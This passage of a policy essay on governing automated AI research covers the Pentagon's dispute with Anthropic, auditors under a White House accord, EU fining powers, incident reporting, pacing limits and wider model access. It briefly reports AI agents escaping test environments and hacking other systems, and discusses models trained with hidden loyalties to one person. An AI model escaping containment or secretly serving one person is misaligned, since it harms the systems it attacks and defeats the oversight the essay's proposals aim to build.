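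Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, which would limit this dependence. He would lose those alternatives if one developer pulled far ahead. The Pentagon would then be the more dependent side, and using the Defense Production Act, or outright seizure, would look more attractive than finding another supplier.

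The case also shows that a developer may have little control over a model after delivering it. The court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits on the Pentagon's version of Claude or directly see how the Pentagon used it. Because the limits were purely contractual, a government willing to break the contract could have ignored them unless the model itself refused, though it would still have needed Anthropic for the next model.

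### Auditors and fines

Two other government measures bear more directly on AI research. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

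An auditor could check for some of the dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe if given access to unreleased models and to records of who instructs them, but not if shown only written policies. The accord is evidence that the White House can get companies to accept some scrutiny. It does not yet show control over automated research, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment and nobody has tested the audits.

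Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). On revenue of $65 billion, 3% would be just under $2 billion. That is a serious penalty for a company selling a product, but a company that believed it was months from a decisive lead might simply pay it.

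Restricting sales has a similar weakness, since a developer can do research with a model that it does not sell in Europe. For now, the Commission's clearest powers are over products, but a better test of its authority may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research of this kind. If the Commission prevailed, it would have established some authority over what happens inside the companies.

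### Which arrangements might harden

The people in charge of a company can easily change its rules, while anyone else would find it hard to. OpenAI, for instance, began as a nonprofit and has since restructured its business as a public benefit corporation. If automation removed the staff who might object, the people in charge could keep their positions while rewriting the charter as often as they liked, including the rules that first gave them control.

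State control could also outlast the reason for it, because ending it would require officials to give up something valuable. But the US government has returned industries it seized. It took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them in March 1920. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. In those cases, the companies still had owners and staff who could resume running them, and courts could act before the seizure had changed much. If AI research were running ten times as fast, those two months would bring about a year and a half of progress at the earlier pace.

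Emergency rules are the most likely to be in force during a sudden acceleration, since governments can issue them quickly. They can also last a long time. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, because presidents found it easier to keep renewing it than to decide what should replace it. But an emergency like this has to be renewed each year, and a later president can choose not to.

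The rules in force when AI research is automated may persist because legislation is slow. If a law takes two years to pass and the acceleration lasts one, legislators cannot change the rules until it is over. By then, the winners might be strong enough to block any changes. Chan and colleagues accept the premise that legislation could be too slow, so they want governments to prepare in advance.

Rapid change can make a rule ineffective even while it remains in force. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if it was trained with more than 10^25. If better software cut the computing power needed for a given ability a hundredfold, a developer could match a 10^26 model with 10^24 operations, and neither rule's threshold would be met. The leader would probably still train larger models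 and remain covered, but followers with dangerous systems might not be.

Both sides seem right, but about different kinds of rules. A precise limit can become useless within months, whereas a rule about who may inspect a developer or order it to stop does not depend on how its models work. Slow lawmaking also explains why a rule would persist while progress is fast, but not why it would last for centuries afterwards. For that, someone would have to keep enforcing it.

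### How much was settled earlier

Universities, charities and small countries already have too few chips and too little capital to take the lead, however well they use the months around automation. Laws also limit the options, because officials need legal authority to inspect an unreleased model, and a legislature may be too slow to grant it once progress accelerates.

Control of the companies that remain seems more open. In February 2026, a minister and a chief executive could each have decided differently within three days. The California court notes that the Pentagon went on negotiating immediately after the blacklisting and told Anthropic "we are very close here". Capoccia asks for evidence of a near miss before calling an outcome open, and this is good evidence of one. But a new contract, another court ruling or the next president could still reverse the result, so the dispute does not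 meet the test of lasting effects. A similar dispute would meet it if it took place when the loser could never recover.

Earlier choices therefore do more to determine who could control the leading developer than who will. Employees who want to influence the outcome can bargain only while their employers need them, so a letter signed by 1,300 of them may matter much less after AI has taken over their work. For staff, and for any legislature that has not yet acted, the important decisions probably come before full automation.

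### Reporting what happens inside

Most proposals to keep the outcome open start by requiring developers to disclose information. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models used only inside a company, but IFP points out that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken out and hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to send the government confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

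Proposals differ on what else the law should require. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how far research is automated and how fast AI is improving. IFP thinks companies should publish such figures voluntarily, with legal requirements limited to subjects such as risk management, incidents and model specifications. Voluntary reporting protects commercial secrets better, but the company most likely to abuse its position would have the most reason to withhold the figures.

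Somebody also has to check the reports. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball compares the present system to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without any auditors. Within a day of OpenAI releasing a new coding model in February 2026, a campaign group accused it of breaking SB 53, and no trusted body could settle the argument. Ball favours private auditors under federal oversight. He warns that the industry might capture them, that their fees might keep new companies out, or that audits might become box-ticking. (He advises a nonprofit that works on AI verification and has a small stake in an AI insurance startup.)

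Chan and colleagues also suggest placing outside supervisors in some companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants. These supervisors would see more than annual auditors, but a government could use them to learn what to seize.

Many of the proposed measures are about the safety and speed of research. An auditor looking for a dangerous concentration of power would also want to know how many people can instruct the research AI, change its training or delete its logs, and whether any of them can do so alone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues' proposed measures include the number of researchers and lists of what AI may do without approval, which would provide part of this information.

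### Pacing and its risks

Under IFP's proposal for conditional pacing, the government and companies would agree in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous above some threshold. A developer that crossed it would have incentives to move people and chips to safety research, defences or new uses of existing AI. IFP does not think current evidence justifies applying such a scheme.

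The design of a limit on AI development would affect who stays ahead. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a follower, and a rule lets every developer improve its AI at most tenfold a year. The rule would give institutions more time, but if both developers move at the limit, they stay three months apart. If the rule instead stops everyone at the same level until they meet a safety condition, the follower can catch up while the leader waits.

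Either kind of rule would need to cover a developer's whole research effort. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, it moved most of the computing power to other models. Rivals would also have to believe that everyone else was complying. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a game-theory analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which competing companies can slow down if they have enough trust and transparency. IFP thinks the US could enforce limits on its own companies today by threatening legal action, but that a reliable agreement with China would probably need better technology to verify compliance.

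The most serious danger is that a government would use pacing to choose which developer wins. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed scheme could let it slow every developer except a favoured one. This worry is realistic, because a federal court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. If officials had been able to halt research on vague security grounds in February 2026, they might have used that power against Anthropic alone.

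Published thresholds that applied to every developer would reduce this risk. So would orders that expired after a few weeks unless a court or another independent body renewed them. An ordinary lawsuit would take so long that, without an expiry date, a developer could lose its position for good before winning its case.

### Wider access

Another approach is to stop anyone from having the best models to themselves. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that developers open their internal models to outsiders, including competitors. Developers that are behind could then use the leader's best research model, so the leader could no longer protect its lead through secrecy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several groups. Chan and colleagues would give courts, legislatures and civil society AI tools to check the executive.

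The proposal leaves some practical questions unanswered. Someone has to decide which companies get access, which gives a government another chance to favour its friends. A developer might give outsiders a weakened version of its model, or charge rivals so much that they could hardly use it. Access would also help competitors distill the model, and a system that is very good at hacking becomes more dangerous as more people use it. Giving access only to a few courts, regulators and auditors would avoid much of that danger, but would do less to help trailing developers catch up.

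Wider access would also do little about hidden loyalties, and could spread them. If a developer had trained its model to secretly serve one person, every ministry and competitor that relied on the model would also depend on that person. Outsiders would need to examine how the developer trained the model, and some of them should do so using AI from a different developer.
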